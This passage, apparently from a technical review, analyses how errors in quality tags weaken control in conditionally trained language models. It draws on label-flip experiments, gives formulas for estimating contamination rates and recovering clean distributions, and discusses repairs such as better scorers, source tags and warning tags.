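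Repeated optimisation can also change what a high toxicity score means. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied filtering and steering methods and asked people to rate the results. Average toxicity fell in both the Perspective scores and the human ratings. But after the strongest measures, the raters judged most of the text that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In one filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". In a loop like Quark's, harmless text of this kind could fill the worst bin, and the model would learn to avoid the subject when given the top tag.

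Quark's penalty for moving away from the original model gives limited protection at its usual strength. Removing it changed maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and raised perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3. Gao and colleagues found that a similar penalty in reinforcement learning worked much like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve true quality for a given amount of change from the original model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

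An independent check on quality should help more. Kang and colleagues added a robot's attempt to the pool only if it had completed the task, so a fast but failed attempt could not enter the top bin. For text, a second scorer that makes different errors could provide a similar check.

Coarser scores can help too. Viswanathan and colleagues ran a scorer several times with random parts of its network switched off, used the variation to estimate its uncertainty, and grouped answers whose scores were too close to separate reliably. Models trained on these grouped scores with reinforcement learning exploited the scorer's errors less. On tests of mathematics and following instructions, they were never significantly worse than models trained on the raw scores, and were often much better. Unlike Quark's equal-sized bins, these groups can vary in size to fit the number of equally good answers.

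## Experiments that flipped labels at random

To test the mixture formula directly, researchers would train the same language model several times, flip a different share of its quality tags at random each time, and measure its behaviour under both tags. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. But researchers have trained image generators with wrong labels, and one team flipped the labels that a filter used to remove text from a language model's training data. This evidence is indirect, but some of it can be compared numerically with the formula.

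Large-scale training with quality tags offers only a hint that noisy labels reduce the benefit of tagging. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) put one of five quality labels, from "low" to "high", before documents and trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on them. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 46.8 without labels, 53.2 with labels on every document, and 53.1 with labels on only the 15% of the data that came from selected mathematics and code collections. The team suggests that labels on ordinary web pages were noisier and diluted the benefit. But they did not measure how many labels were wrong, and labelling every document gave a much better result than partial labelling on one mathematics test and a much worse result on another.

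### Image generators with wrong labels

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained diffusion models to generate images of the class named by a label. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. With probability e, they replaced an image's label with a random label from the other classes. They also lengthened the training so that every model was trained on as many correct labels as the clean one. They then requested classes at random and scored each model by the share of its images that a separately trained classifier assigned to the requested class.

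The classes are equal in size, so a share 1 − e of the images under each label truly belong there, and the rest come evenly from the other classes. If A is the score of the clean model and C is the number of classes, pure mixing predicts

score = (1 − e)A + e(1 − A)/(C − 1)

The second term covers cases in which the generator draws the wrong class and the classifier mistakes it for the requested one. For CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, the prediction is 0.5 × 94.1% + 0.5 × 5.9%/9, or 47.4%. The same formula gives the other predictions (own calculation).

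| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, predicted | CIFAR-10, observed | CIFAR-100, predicted | CIFAR-100, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.1% | – | 65.2% |
| 9% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| 23% | 72.5% | 69.9% | 50.3% | 38.9% |
| 33% | 62.9% | 57.9% | 43.6% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 40.6% | 32.8% | 17.0% |

Mixing accounts for 86–89% of the loss on CIFAR-10 but only 54–67% on CIFAR-100 (own calculation). Every observed score is below its prediction, so the gap factor is best treated as an optimistic estimate. The generators behaved as if the error rate were 12–17% higher than its true value on CIFAR-10 and 49–86% higher on CIFAR-100. With two tags, a balanced corpus and a flip rate of 5%, the formula predicts that 90% of the control gap remains. If the effective error rate rose as much as it did on CIFAR-10, about 88% would remain, and if it rose as much as on CIFAR-100, as little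 as 81% could remain (own calculation).

It isn't clear what caused the extra loss. A shortage of correct labels probably wasn't the cause, because the longer training made up for the wrong ones. The generators may have relied too little on the labels, as could happen when noise makes a tag less useful in training. This would probably do more harm on CIFAR-100, since it has only 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

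Some images may also have looked like a mix of classes. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* shows that, while an image is still mostly noise, the best possible generator follows a weighted average of the classes mixed under its label. The weights shift towards a single class as the image becomes clear. An imperfect generator might not complete that shift, and a classifier could then assign the resulting image to almost any class. Peng and Jin report one number per setting, without error bars, so chance may also have contributed.

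The same share of wrong labels does more harm with two tags than with ten classes, because a flipped tag always becomes its opposite, while a wrong class label can be any of nine alternatives. If a third of the labels are wrong, pure mixing preserves 63% of the separation between ten equal classes, but only 33% between two equal tags (own calculation).

### A second check on the mixture

Other experiments allow a rougher check with a different measure. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* reports results for ordinary generators trained with 20% and 40% of their labels flipped. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (Chen, Dobbie and colleagues, 2025) repeats those figures for the CIFAR datasets and adds results at 60% and 80%.

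One of their measures, class-wise density, counts how many real images of the requested class have a given generated image in their immediate neighbourhood, then averages the counts over all generated images. It should therefore change in proportion to the mixture. If images of the wrong class added nothing to the count, a share 1 − e of the clean density would remain. But a picture of a cat can resemble some dogs, so images of the wrong class should add a little, and pure mixing should leave at least that share. The table shows how much of the clean density remained (own calculation). MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

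| Wrong labels | Least that pure mixing allows | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 71% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | – | 52% | 52% |
| 80% | 20% | – | 37% | 30% |

The results broadly fit the formula. At 20% and 40%, CIFAR-100 lies almost exactly on the minimum. Its many similar classes should have kept it higher, so there may be some extra loss here too. This check is weaker than the first because nobody reported how much the wrong-class images added.

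The same work also supports the claim that boundary errors do less harm than uniform mistagging. The researchers flipped CIFAR-100 labels only to a similar class, which resembles a boundary error. At an error rate of 20%, 87% of the density remained, and at 40%, 73% remained.

Flipping labels at random doesn't change the training images, so a generator that fits its training data should produce equally realistic images whatever the error rate. Peng and Jin measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares all the generated images with real ones and ignores their labels; a lower distance is better. With half the labels wrong, the distance rose only from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. The flips therefore mostly damaged the link between label and image.

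This stability has limits. Chen and colleagues report that the distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.92 with clean labels to 5.84 with 80% of them wrong. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 2.51 to 11.13. They argue that when each label covers images from many classes, the model struggles to learn consistent features early in training. The mixture formula doesn't include this effect, which should matter less for quality tags because two equally common tags already carry no information at a flip rate of 50%.

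### Language models trained on wrong tokens

Peng and Jin contrast their fragile image generators with language models, which they call remarkably resilient. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 9 billion tokens of web text. At each position, with probability e, they replaced the token the model had to predict with a random one from its vocabulary of 50,257, but left the preceding text correct. With half the target tokens replaced, the model's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which looks modest compared with the collapse in the image scores.

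Much of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. If a fraction e of the tokens is replaced at random, a model that fits the corrupted data gives each correct token 1 − e times its former probability, plus a negligible share of the random replacements. Loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it should rise by −ln(1 − e). Peng and Jin also ran a version with a fixed amount of training, and the next table compares its results with this prediction (own calculation).

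| Replaced tokens | Predicted rise in loss | Observed rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Mixing explains 84–88% of the rise, almost the same proportion as on CIFAR-10. With longer training, the observed rise at 50% was 0.72, even closer to the prediction.

A rise of 0.69 means that the model gives each correct token half its former probability. If it sampled text from those predictions, about half of its tokens would be random and the text would be unreadable. On the same logarithmic scale, the fall in the CIFAR-10 score from 94.1% to 40.6% is a loss of 0.84, not much more than the language model's 0.72, while the CIFAR-100 loss is clearly worse at 1.35 (own calculation). The language model was therefore about as vulnerable to random errors as the CIFAR-10 generator.

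Wrong labels harmed image classifiers much less. With half the labels wrong and twice as much training, a classifier for 1,000 classes scored 74.8%, compared with 73.8% for one trained on clean labels. Without the extra training, it scored 71.1%. A classifier outputs the single most likely class, and the correct label is still far more common than any one wrong label.

The advantage disappears when all the errors in a class get the same wrong label. Peng and Jin also tested this kind of error by giving each mislabelled example the next class on the list. On CIFAR-10, the classifier still scored 88.0% with a third of the labels wrong. It scored 40.7% at 50%, where the correct label and the wrong one are equally common. Two quality tags resemble this kind of error because each can only be mistaken for the other.

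The wrong labels also made training less stable. Peng and Jin needed batches twelve times the usual size for training to converge on the language model with half its targets corrupted. They found that correct examples pushed the model in similar directions, while corrupted ones pushed it in unrelated directions and partly cancelled out. Larger batches should help less with flipped tags, because a flipped tag always links text to the same wrong alternative, so the errors add up to a consistent push towards the mixture.

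### Is a tag a sparse signal?

Peng and Jin attribute the contrast between their models to how much information each has to work from. A class label is sparse, giving almost no detail about the image the model must draw, while a long passage is rich and narrows down the next token. In their view, rich conditioning helps a model overcome errors in its training data.

They tested this by comparing translation with summarisation, using two models with the same architecture and number of training examples. For translation, 99.9% of the source texts were under about 153 tokens long, while for summarisation, 99.9% of the news articles were under 2,343. For the wrong targets, they used the output of partly trained models, which resembles real mistakes more than random tokens do. Replacing half the targets raised the loss by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation.

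The percentages exaggerate the difference because the summarisation model started with a higher loss. In absolute terms, the rises were 0.80 and 0.61 (own calculation). The tasks also differ in many ways besides source length. A poor summary may share more words with a good one than a poor translation does, which would make wrong targets less harmful in summarisation. Peng and Jin acknowledge that the tasks are fundamentally different, and say they chose them for a large contrast in context. More importantly for tagging, they corrupted the targets and left the source texts correct, whereas a wrong tag corrupts the condition.

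The image results don't fit the explanation well either. The CIFAR-100 generator lost more control than the CIFAR-10 generator, even though its labels carry more information (6.6 bits each, compared with 3.3). By Peng and Jin's formula, CIFAR-100 labels also keep more of their information when half of them are wrong, about 35% compared with 22% (own calculation). The number of training images per class may matter more than the amount of information in each label.

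A quality tag carries at most one bit, which is less information than either kind of class label carries. A tagged language model also uses the preceding text, which is richer, but that text mainly helps the model continue in a similar way. Rich context can therefore work against control, as in the earlier example of a hostile prompt.

Rich context can also hide the problem during training, since the model's overall loss could look normal while the control gap shrinks. Suppose a harmless sentence about pruning roses has a bad tag by mistake. The sentences before it already make another harmless sentence likely, so the wrong tag hardly affects how well the model predicts the text. But the model still learns from the example that harmless text can follow the bad tag.

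Repeated tags, like those of Korbak and colleagues, could make the signal stronger. If whole passages are either good or bad and the flips are independent, two good tags in a row at a flip rate of 5% are 361-to-1 evidence for good text, compared with 19-to-1 for a single tag (own calculation). Most real documents mix good and bad sentences, so the benefit would be smaller. This approach would also require tags throughout the generated text.

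A condition with many parts, such as the features that Castillo and colleagues use, should withstand errors even better, since the other features could still be correct if one were wrong. Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of rich condition, camera images that guide a robot as it pushes a block onto a target. The block covered 76.6% of the target on average when they distorted 20% of the images, and 68.5% when they distorted 80%. However, a distorted image still shows most of the scene, unlike a flipped tag, which retains nothing of the correct one.

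### Random flips in a filter

The closest experiment on language models is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which tested filtering as a way to keep medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models. A classifier labelled each token in the training data as medical or not, and the models did not learn to predict the medical ones.

The team then flipped these labels at random, in both directions, and trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. With the classifier's own error rate of 11% and a flip probability of r, the total error rate is

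1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r

A flip rate of 10% therefore raises the total from 11% to 18.8%, because some flips correct an existing mistake (own calculation).

The team measured success by how much less computing power an ordinary model needed to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. Without added flips, the factor was more than 7,000 for the team's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. The team reports the results with flips only as a graph and describes the relationship as a power law. A small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but had less effect when it was already high.

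The text a filter keeps has the same make-up as the text a tagger would mark good. If 10% of a corpus is medical and the only errors are labels flipped at a rate of 5%, medical text makes up 0.58% of what the filter keeps (own calculation). The contamination rate α for a good tag is therefore also 0.58%. With either method, the model learns from the missed text as if it were acceptable.

The comparison doesn't extend to bad text that is identified correctly, which a filter withholds but tagging uses for training under the bad tag. A tagged model can therefore know everything in the bad text, and a wrong tag only affects when that knowledge appears. A filtered model gets this knowledge from the bad text the filter missed, so the total amount of missed text matters as well as its share. In the example above, a corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain 50 million medical tokens that the filter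 missed (own calculation). A model can learn many facts from that much text even if it rarely writes about medicine unprompted.

The steep loss at low error rates is therefore weak support for the similarly steep fall in the gap factor. A filter has no bad tag that mislabelled good text could dilute, so its loss must come mainly from the medical text it misses. Randomly flipping token labels also leaves scattered medical words in the training data, whereas a wrong sentence tag affects a whole statement.

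Mistakes in a classifier's own training labels can do less harm. The same team had a small classifier label text, then trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one when the labels applied to single tokens, but less accurate when they applied to whole documents.

The team also tried a lower threshold, which makes the filter remove more text. With enough computing power, this brought models closer to the goal of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge, though performance fell somewhat on all kinds of text. This test used the original classifier without random flips, so it does not show that a lower threshold can undo random errors. A lower threshold catches medical text that scored slightly too low, but a random flip made after scoring does not depend on the score. With a flip rate of 5%, at least 5% of the medical tokens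 would stay in the training data however low the threshold was.

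## Measuring tag errors and recovering lost control

A developer who suspects wrong tags can check the training data before training a model. Relabelling a few thousand passages lets the developer estimate the contamination rates and use them to predict the control gap. If the trained model's gap is smaller than predicted, the pattern of the shortfall helps locate the cause. The choice of repair depends mainly on which tag has to work and whether the errors are random.

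### Estimating the contamination rates

The first step is to draw two random samples, one of good-tagged text and one of bad-tagged text. A single sample of the whole corpus would be wasteful. In the earlier example, where 1% of the text is bad and the flip rate is 5%, a sample of 2,000 passages would include only about 118 with the bad tag.

A more reliable judge then labels each passage without seeing its tag. The judge can be a group of careful readers, or a stronger model that is also given the surrounding text. The share of good-tagged passages that the judge labels bad estimates α, and the share of bad-tagged passages that it labels good estimates β.

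For a true rate p and a sample of n passages, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. In the example, β is 84%, so 1,000 bad-tagged passages would give its value to within 2.3 percentage points. The gap factor has nearly the same uncertainty, so its interval would run from about 14% to 18% (own calculation).

A small α takes far more samples to measure. In the example α is 0.05%, so a sample of 1,000 good-tagged passages would contain no bad text about 59% of the time. Finding none would still leave an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, or 0.3%, which is six times the true value. The table shows how many samples are needed (own calculation).

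| True α | Passages for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one | Passages to estimate α to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 192,000 |

Someone who only wants the gap factor can stop at 1,000 passages per tag, because such a small α barely affects that factor. A chatbot operator, who depends on a low α, has more reason to use the larger sample.

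The judge's own mistakes matter most when α is small. Suppose 20,000 good-tagged passages contain 10 bad ones, and the judge wrongly calls 0.5% of good text bad. It would flag about 110 passages, and α would look eleven times too high. Reading those 110 again by hand solves this cheaply. Bad passages that the judge misses are harder to find, so the developer should also test the judge on text already known to be bad. If the judge misses a share m of bad text and wrongly flags a share f of good text, then

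true α = (observed α − f) / (1 − m − f)

The scorer's overall accuracy can't replace these samples. When 1% of text is bad, a scorer that tags everything good is 99% accurate, while one with a 5% flip rate is only 95% accurate. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer balanced error, the average of the error rates on good and bad text. Balanced error is 50% for the first scorer but only 5% for the second, even though 84% of the text the second scorer tags bad is good. It is this low because balanced error doesn't account for how rare bad text is.

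Maini and colleagues compared several scorers for web text with labels from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. One scorer, a profanity checker, caught 3% of the text that GPT-4o-mini labelled as at all unsafe and 9% of the text it labelled as moderately unsafe or worse. On a corpus with little unsafe text, the checker could still have looked accurate overall.

### Predicting the gap and measuring it

The next step needs an evaluator, meaning a scorer that played no part in assigning the tags. The developer uses it to measure three gaps:

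1. The clean gap is the difference in average score between text that the judge called bad and text that it called good. The two samples have to be weighted by how much of the corpus each tag covers.
2. The data gap is the difference between bad-tagged and good-tagged training text. A model that fits its training data should reproduce it.
3. The model gap is the difference between text generated under the two tags.

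Tag errors cause the loss between the clean gap and the data gap, and the model causes any further loss. Suppose the clean gap is 18 points, α is 0.6% and β is 32%. The formula for random errors then predicts a data gap of about 12 points. If the data gap is actually 15, the errors probably fall mostly on borderline text, which weakens control less. If the data gap is 12 but the model gap is 9, the model caused the further 3-point loss.

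The evaluator also makes errors, which shrink every measured gap. If these errors don't depend on the tag, each measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the evaluator's miss rate and false-alarm rate. With the toxicity classifier in *Beyond Accuracy*, the measured gap would be only about 59% of the true gap (own calculation), so a model trained with perfect tags could look as if many of its tags were wrong. Comparing the three gaps as ratios avoids most of this problem, provided the evaluator makes the same kinds of errors on generated text as on training text.

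Sampling settings can distort the comparison too. Korbak and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. The data gap describes the model's unaltered probabilities, so a fair test should use a temperature of 1.

### Reading a shortfall

Four causes of a shortfall should leave different patterns. The patterns in this table are predictions from the earlier arithmetic.

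| Cause | The two tags | Mild and hostile prompts | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tag errors | Rates move towards each other, mostly under the rarer tag | The good tag works on mild prompts, but hostile ones can draw out blatant abuse | The gap levels off near the data gap |
| Boundary errors | The loss is smaller than the formula predicts | Bad text under the good tag is mostly mild or veiled | The gap levels off near the data gap |
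| A tag that the model has not learned to use | Both rates stay close to the rate without a tag | Even fairly mild prompts override the tag | The gap keeps growing |
| A weak model | Text under both tags is clumsy and drifts from its tag | Control is poor on all prompts and fades in long passages | The gap grows slowly, and a larger model does better |

Random errors and an unlearned tag are easy to confuse because both pull the two rates towards the rate without a tag. They can be distinguished by the data gap in the training text, which is small when the tags have random errors but large when the model has failed to learn the tag and so doesn't reproduce the gap.

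Several measurements during training are better than one. When Korbak and colleagues added tags to a model after ordinary pretraining, both its general ability and its avoidance of bad text got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. They had tried to prevent this by starting the new tags near the average of the model's existing token representations. A developer who tested the model only then might have blamed the tags.

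A shortfall can also have two causes at once. If a tenth of the tags are wrong and training stops early, the model gap will be below the data gap and still rising, but it will never reach the clean gap, even with more training.

### A pilot with known flips

A developer could test the formula on its own data with a small pilot, about the size of Korbak and colleagues' set-up. It would train the same model four times, with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the tags flipped at random. To keep the runs as similar as possible, it would use the same text, order and starting weights each time, and each larger set of flips would include the smaller ones.

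The formula for the gap factor applies even if some of the original tags are wrong, because flips mix the text under the two tags in a predictable way whatever the text contains. The share of text originally tagged bad replaces the base rate, and the result is the share of the original model's gap that remains, where the original model is the one trained on unflipped tags. If that model has toxicity rates of 2% under the good tag and 20% under the bad tag, the expected results are as follows (own calculation).

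| Flipped tags | Half tagged bad: good tag / bad tag | Gap remaining | A tenth tagged bad: good tag / bad tag | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% / 20.0% | 100% | 2.0% / 20.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.9% / 19.1% | 90% | 2.1% / 14.2% | 67% |
| 10% | 3.8% / 18.2% | 80% | 2.2% / 11.0% | 49% |
| 20% | 5.6% / 16.4% | 60% | 2.5% / 7.5% | 28% |

The expected curve is a straight line when the tags are equally common. When the bad tag is rare, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The measured points will probably lie somewhat below the expected curve, as they did for the image generators.

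Ushio and colleagues use a similar idea to check methods that estimate the lowest balanced error achievable on a dataset. The true value is unknown for real data, so they replace a known share ν of the labels with random ones and check whether the estimates follow the formula for how that value must change. If the random labels have the same mix of classes as the originals, a lowest balanced error of t becomes (1 − ν)t + ν/2.

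The same trick would simplify the pilot. If the developer replaces a share ν of the tags with random draws from the existing mix of tags, exactly 1 − ν of the gap should remain, however rare the bad tag is. A run with every tag replaced is a useful control because any gap in that run must come from chance or a measurement fault.

The pilot needs a lot of generated text. Flipping 5% of equally common tags should reduce the gap from 18 points to 16.2, a drop of only 1.9 standard errors with 4,096 passages per tag, but 4.2 with 20,000 (own calculation).

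Measuring the effect of tag errors also requires repeated training runs, because results can vary widely between random seeds. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models with quality tags and repeated some comparisons with three seeds. For one model, tagging raised the success rate by an average of 23% relative to the untagged model, with a standard deviation of 45% across seeds. Using three seeds at each of four flip rates would take twelve runs.

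The developer could also do a run that flips only the tags on text closest to the threshold. If this weakens control much less than the same number of random flips does, the developer can worry less about errors near the threshold.

### Better scores and more cautious tags

A better scorer is the most direct repair, and the only one that reduces both kinds of error with no obvious drawback but cost. However, it has to be much better. At a base rate of 1%, halving the flip rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the gap factor only from 16% to 28% (own calculation).

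Combining two scorers takes fewer resources, but the results depend heavily on the rule for combining them. Maini and colleagues gave each text the higher of two risk scores, so that either scorer could mark it as unsafe. The pair caught 95% of the text that GPT-4o-mini rated as at all unsafe, compared with 77% and 89% for the scorers separately, but it also marked more harmless text as unsafe. Even a single scorer could be far too cautious. One that they tested and rejected gave an article about automatic sunglasses the second-highest risk score, citing self-harm and radiation.

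The next table assumes two scorers that each have a 5% flip rate and make independent errors, on a corpus where 1% of the text is bad (own calculation).

| Rule | α | β | Gap factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 0.05% | 84% | 16% |
| Bad tag if either scorer flags the text | 0.003% | 91% | 9% |
| Bad tag only if both flag it | 0.1% | 22% | 78% |
| Tag only if they agree, otherwise no tag | 0.003% | 22% | 78% |

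Tagging text as bad when either scorer rates it bad suits a chatbot operator, while requiring both to rate it bad suits someone who needs the bad tag. Leaving text untagged when the scorers disagree provides both benefits, but 9.5% of the text then has no tag. The true benefit would be smaller because real scorers make some of the same mistakes. For example, if both miss the same veiled insult, they agree on the wrong tag.

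Leaving uncertain text untagged has a drawback, because the model then sees few tagged examples of borderline text and has to extrapolate how the good tag applies to it. Losing some tags seems tolerable in itself. In their simulation experiments, Yan and colleagues randomly removed tags in two independent rounds, at 15% and 5%, and tagging still helped on average. Together, the two rounds would leave about 19% of examples untagged (own calculation).

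A model may need some untagged training text to perform well without tags. Gao and colleagues, who used web addresses as tags, found that a model trained only on tagged text averaged 50.3 on ten tests when given no tag, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Mixing in 10% untagged text throughout training raised the average to 56.4, and saving that 10% for the end raised it to 56.7.

A stricter threshold for the good tag works when the scorer ranks most bad text correctly but the current threshold is too lenient. If the relabelled samples show that the bad passages among the good-tagged text score close to the threshold, a stricter one will remove them. If their scores are scattered across the whole range, the cause is probably random flips or veiled text, and moving the threshold will mostly discard good examples. A stricter threshold also puts more harmless text under the bad tag, unless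 the developer leaves text between the old and new thresholds untagged.

With more than two tags, using fewer bins reduces small tagging errors but lowers the average quality of the top bin. A sensible compromise is to merge only neighbouring bins that the judge cannot tell apart, and to keep the top bin narrow if its text really is better.

### How much text one tag should cover

Sentence tags beat document tags in Korbak and colleagues' language models, but the robot experiments point the other way.

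Yan and colleagues started from 5,000 simulated demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm, sometimes hesitating or taking detours. They tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one version, they tagged short chunks by how much progress the robot made in ten frames. In another, they gave the whole episode one tag, based on the share of its moments that showed progress. Both versions used five equal-sized bins. After further training on 24 target tasks, each model attempted each task 50 times.

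They also defined progress in two ways, which made six comparisons across the three models. Whole-episode tags gave a higher success rate than chunk tags in five of them. Under one definition, the gains were 3.5, 2.9 and 2.0 percentage points. In the sixth comparison, chunk tags gave a success rate 3.9 points higher.

The quality scores were only moderately accurate. Three people marked unproductive stretches in 50 demonstrations, and the episode scores had rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.53 with their judgements. A whole-episode tag may average out errors in the chunk scores. For example, if a scorer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each sentence, a majority vote over five sentences of the same quality is wrong about 0.9% of the time (own calculation).

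Yan and colleagues suggest instead that episode tags work better because they give the model a consistent context and help it distinguish overall styles of movement. Their filtering results also count against noise as the only explanation. When they discarded the worse half of the data instead of tagging it, chunk scores did better than episode scores in four comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. If chunk scores were simply too noisy, filtering by them should have worked poorly too. However, they did not measure how well the chunk scores matched human judgement, and with three seeds the average advantage of episode tags disappeared for one of the three models.

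The language and robot results can both be right if quality varies more within an article than within a robot episode. An operator's skill probably stays about the same throughout an episode, whereas a polite article can quote one vicious sentence. A majority vote over five sentences would tag that sentence as good every time. The judge's labels can help decide whether to use such a vote, because they show how often neighbouring sentences belong to the same class. A scorer could also read the whole paragraph but tag each sentence separately, which would give it more context without forcing one tag onto mixed text.

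### Tags from known sources

Web addresses can serve as tags without a scorer. In MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", Gao and colleagues used text tagged with web addresses for the first 90% of training and plain text for the rest. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average score on the ten tests, so MeCo used 33% less data.

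Users could also steer the model by putting a web address at the start of the prompt. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Toxic output was several times less likely with Wikipedia's address than with no address.

The toxicity result is stronger than Korbak and colleagues' in one respect, because Detoxify graded the text but had no part in tagging it. The model therefore could not have learned Detoxify's standard from the tags. However, Wikipedia's address also made the ordinary model less toxic, though by a smaller amount, so some of the effect comes from what any language model learns about Wikipedia without special training.

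Replacing each address with a random string during training gave the same average of 56.7 on the tests of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that the model benefits from information about which documents belong together and learns on its own what each group is like. The result does not cover toxicity.

A site is only a rough guide to quality, which weakens the case for source tags. The developer can measure how rough by treating text from one site as "good-tagged" and estimating its α in the usual way. Source tags also can't help with text of unknown origin. They may work best alongside quality tags, since a broken scorer wouldn't affect the site addresses.

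### A warning tag on harmful text only

Maini and colleagues used no good tag. They placed their warning tag at random points in unsafe text, with the tags amounting to 5% of the sequence length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

During generation, a search procedure compares several possible continuations at each step. It discards the half most likely to be followed immediately by the warning tag and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

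The team measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model carried out. All of their 1.7-billion-parameter models did well right after safety training. Differences appeared when the team trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining | Attack success after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
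| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus the warning tag | About 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, with the warning tag only in later training | About 30% |

Removing unsafe text made the model slightly easier to attack, which supports tagging over filtering. The drop from 20% to 8% is the best estimate of what the tag added, though it probably includes the effect of the search. Comparing 8% with 30% exaggerates how much early tagging matters, because the 30% model also seems to have lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education.

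The search should tolerate random tag errors better than generation under a tag does. Let r be the probability that a passage is unsafe. With a miss rate of ε_B and a false-alarm rate of ε_G, the probability that the warning tag comes next is roughly

0.05 × [ε_G + r(1 − ε_B − ε_G)]

The tag probability rises with r as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, so random errors do not change which candidates look most dangerous (own calculation). With both rates at 5%, a passage that is 1% likely to be unsafe gets a tag probability of about 0.3%, and one that is 90% likely to be unsafe gets 4.3%. The search depends only on this ranking, which may explain why the tag worked so well with scorers that flagged a lot of harmless text.

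The method has several drawbacks. Tag errors bring the probabilities closer together, so the model has to learn smaller differences. If the scorers consistently miss some kind of abuse, the search will miss it too. Checking every candidate takes extra computation. Always discarding half the candidates removes harmless text when all of them are harmless and keeps harmful text when all of them are harmful. The method also offers no way to ask directly for good text.

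### Reversing the mixture

If the errors are random and the contamination rates are known, algebra can recover the clean distributions from the earlier mixtures, written here as P_good and P_bad:

P_good = (1 − α)G + αB

P_bad = βG + (1 − β)B

Multiply the first line by 1 − β and the second by α, then subtract. The B terms cancel, and G is left with a factor of (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ, which equals 1 − α − β. Therefore

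G = [(1 − β)P_good − αP_bad] / (1 − α − β)

The formula for B is similar, with the roles of the tags exchanged:

B = [(1 − α)P_bad − βP_good] / (1 − α − β)

Suppose α and β are both 10% and the toxicity rates under the good and bad tags are 3.8% and 18.2%. The first formula gives 1.125 × 3.8% − 0.125 × 18.2% = 2%, which is the clean rate of the invented model A.

Scott and Zhang use the same weights to train classifiers. They prove that a corrected loss, averaged over contaminated samples, equals the ordinary loss averaged over clean ones. They also show how to combine datasets with different contamination rates. If the examples are independent, the best weight for each dataset is proportional to its sample size times the square of its gap factor. An example from a dataset with a gap factor of 16% should then count 1/25 as much as one from a dataset at 80% (own calculation). A developer could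 use this weighting to train a better scorer from several sets of unreliable labels.

Dividing by the gap factor magnifies errors. With 1% bad text and a 5% flip rate, recovering B requires subtracting 5.2 times the rate under the good tag from 6.2 times the rate under the bad tag. If model A's rates come from 4,096 passages per tag, the recovered rate of 20% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 25%. An error in β has a similar effect. Using 80% or 88% instead of the true 84% would give a recovered rate of 16% or 26% (own calculation). Recovering G is much less prone to error here because very little of the text under the good tag was mislabelled.

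It is harder to generate text from the formula, because it applies to the probabilities of whole texts and a language model writes one token at a time. Each new word changes the share of bad text behind the good tag, just as a prompt does. For a text so far, x, the correct amount to subtract depends on

α P_bad(x) / [(1 − β) P_good(x)]

With exact probabilities, this ratio never exceeds 1 and reaches it only when good text would never begin with x. But the model's probabilities are estimates, and their errors multiply with each token. If each token's contribution is 1% too high, the ratio is 2.7 times too high after 100 tokens. The ratio can then exceed 1, in which case the formula gives negative probabilities. This is most likely after a hostile prompt, where the ratio is already close to 1 and the correction is needed most.

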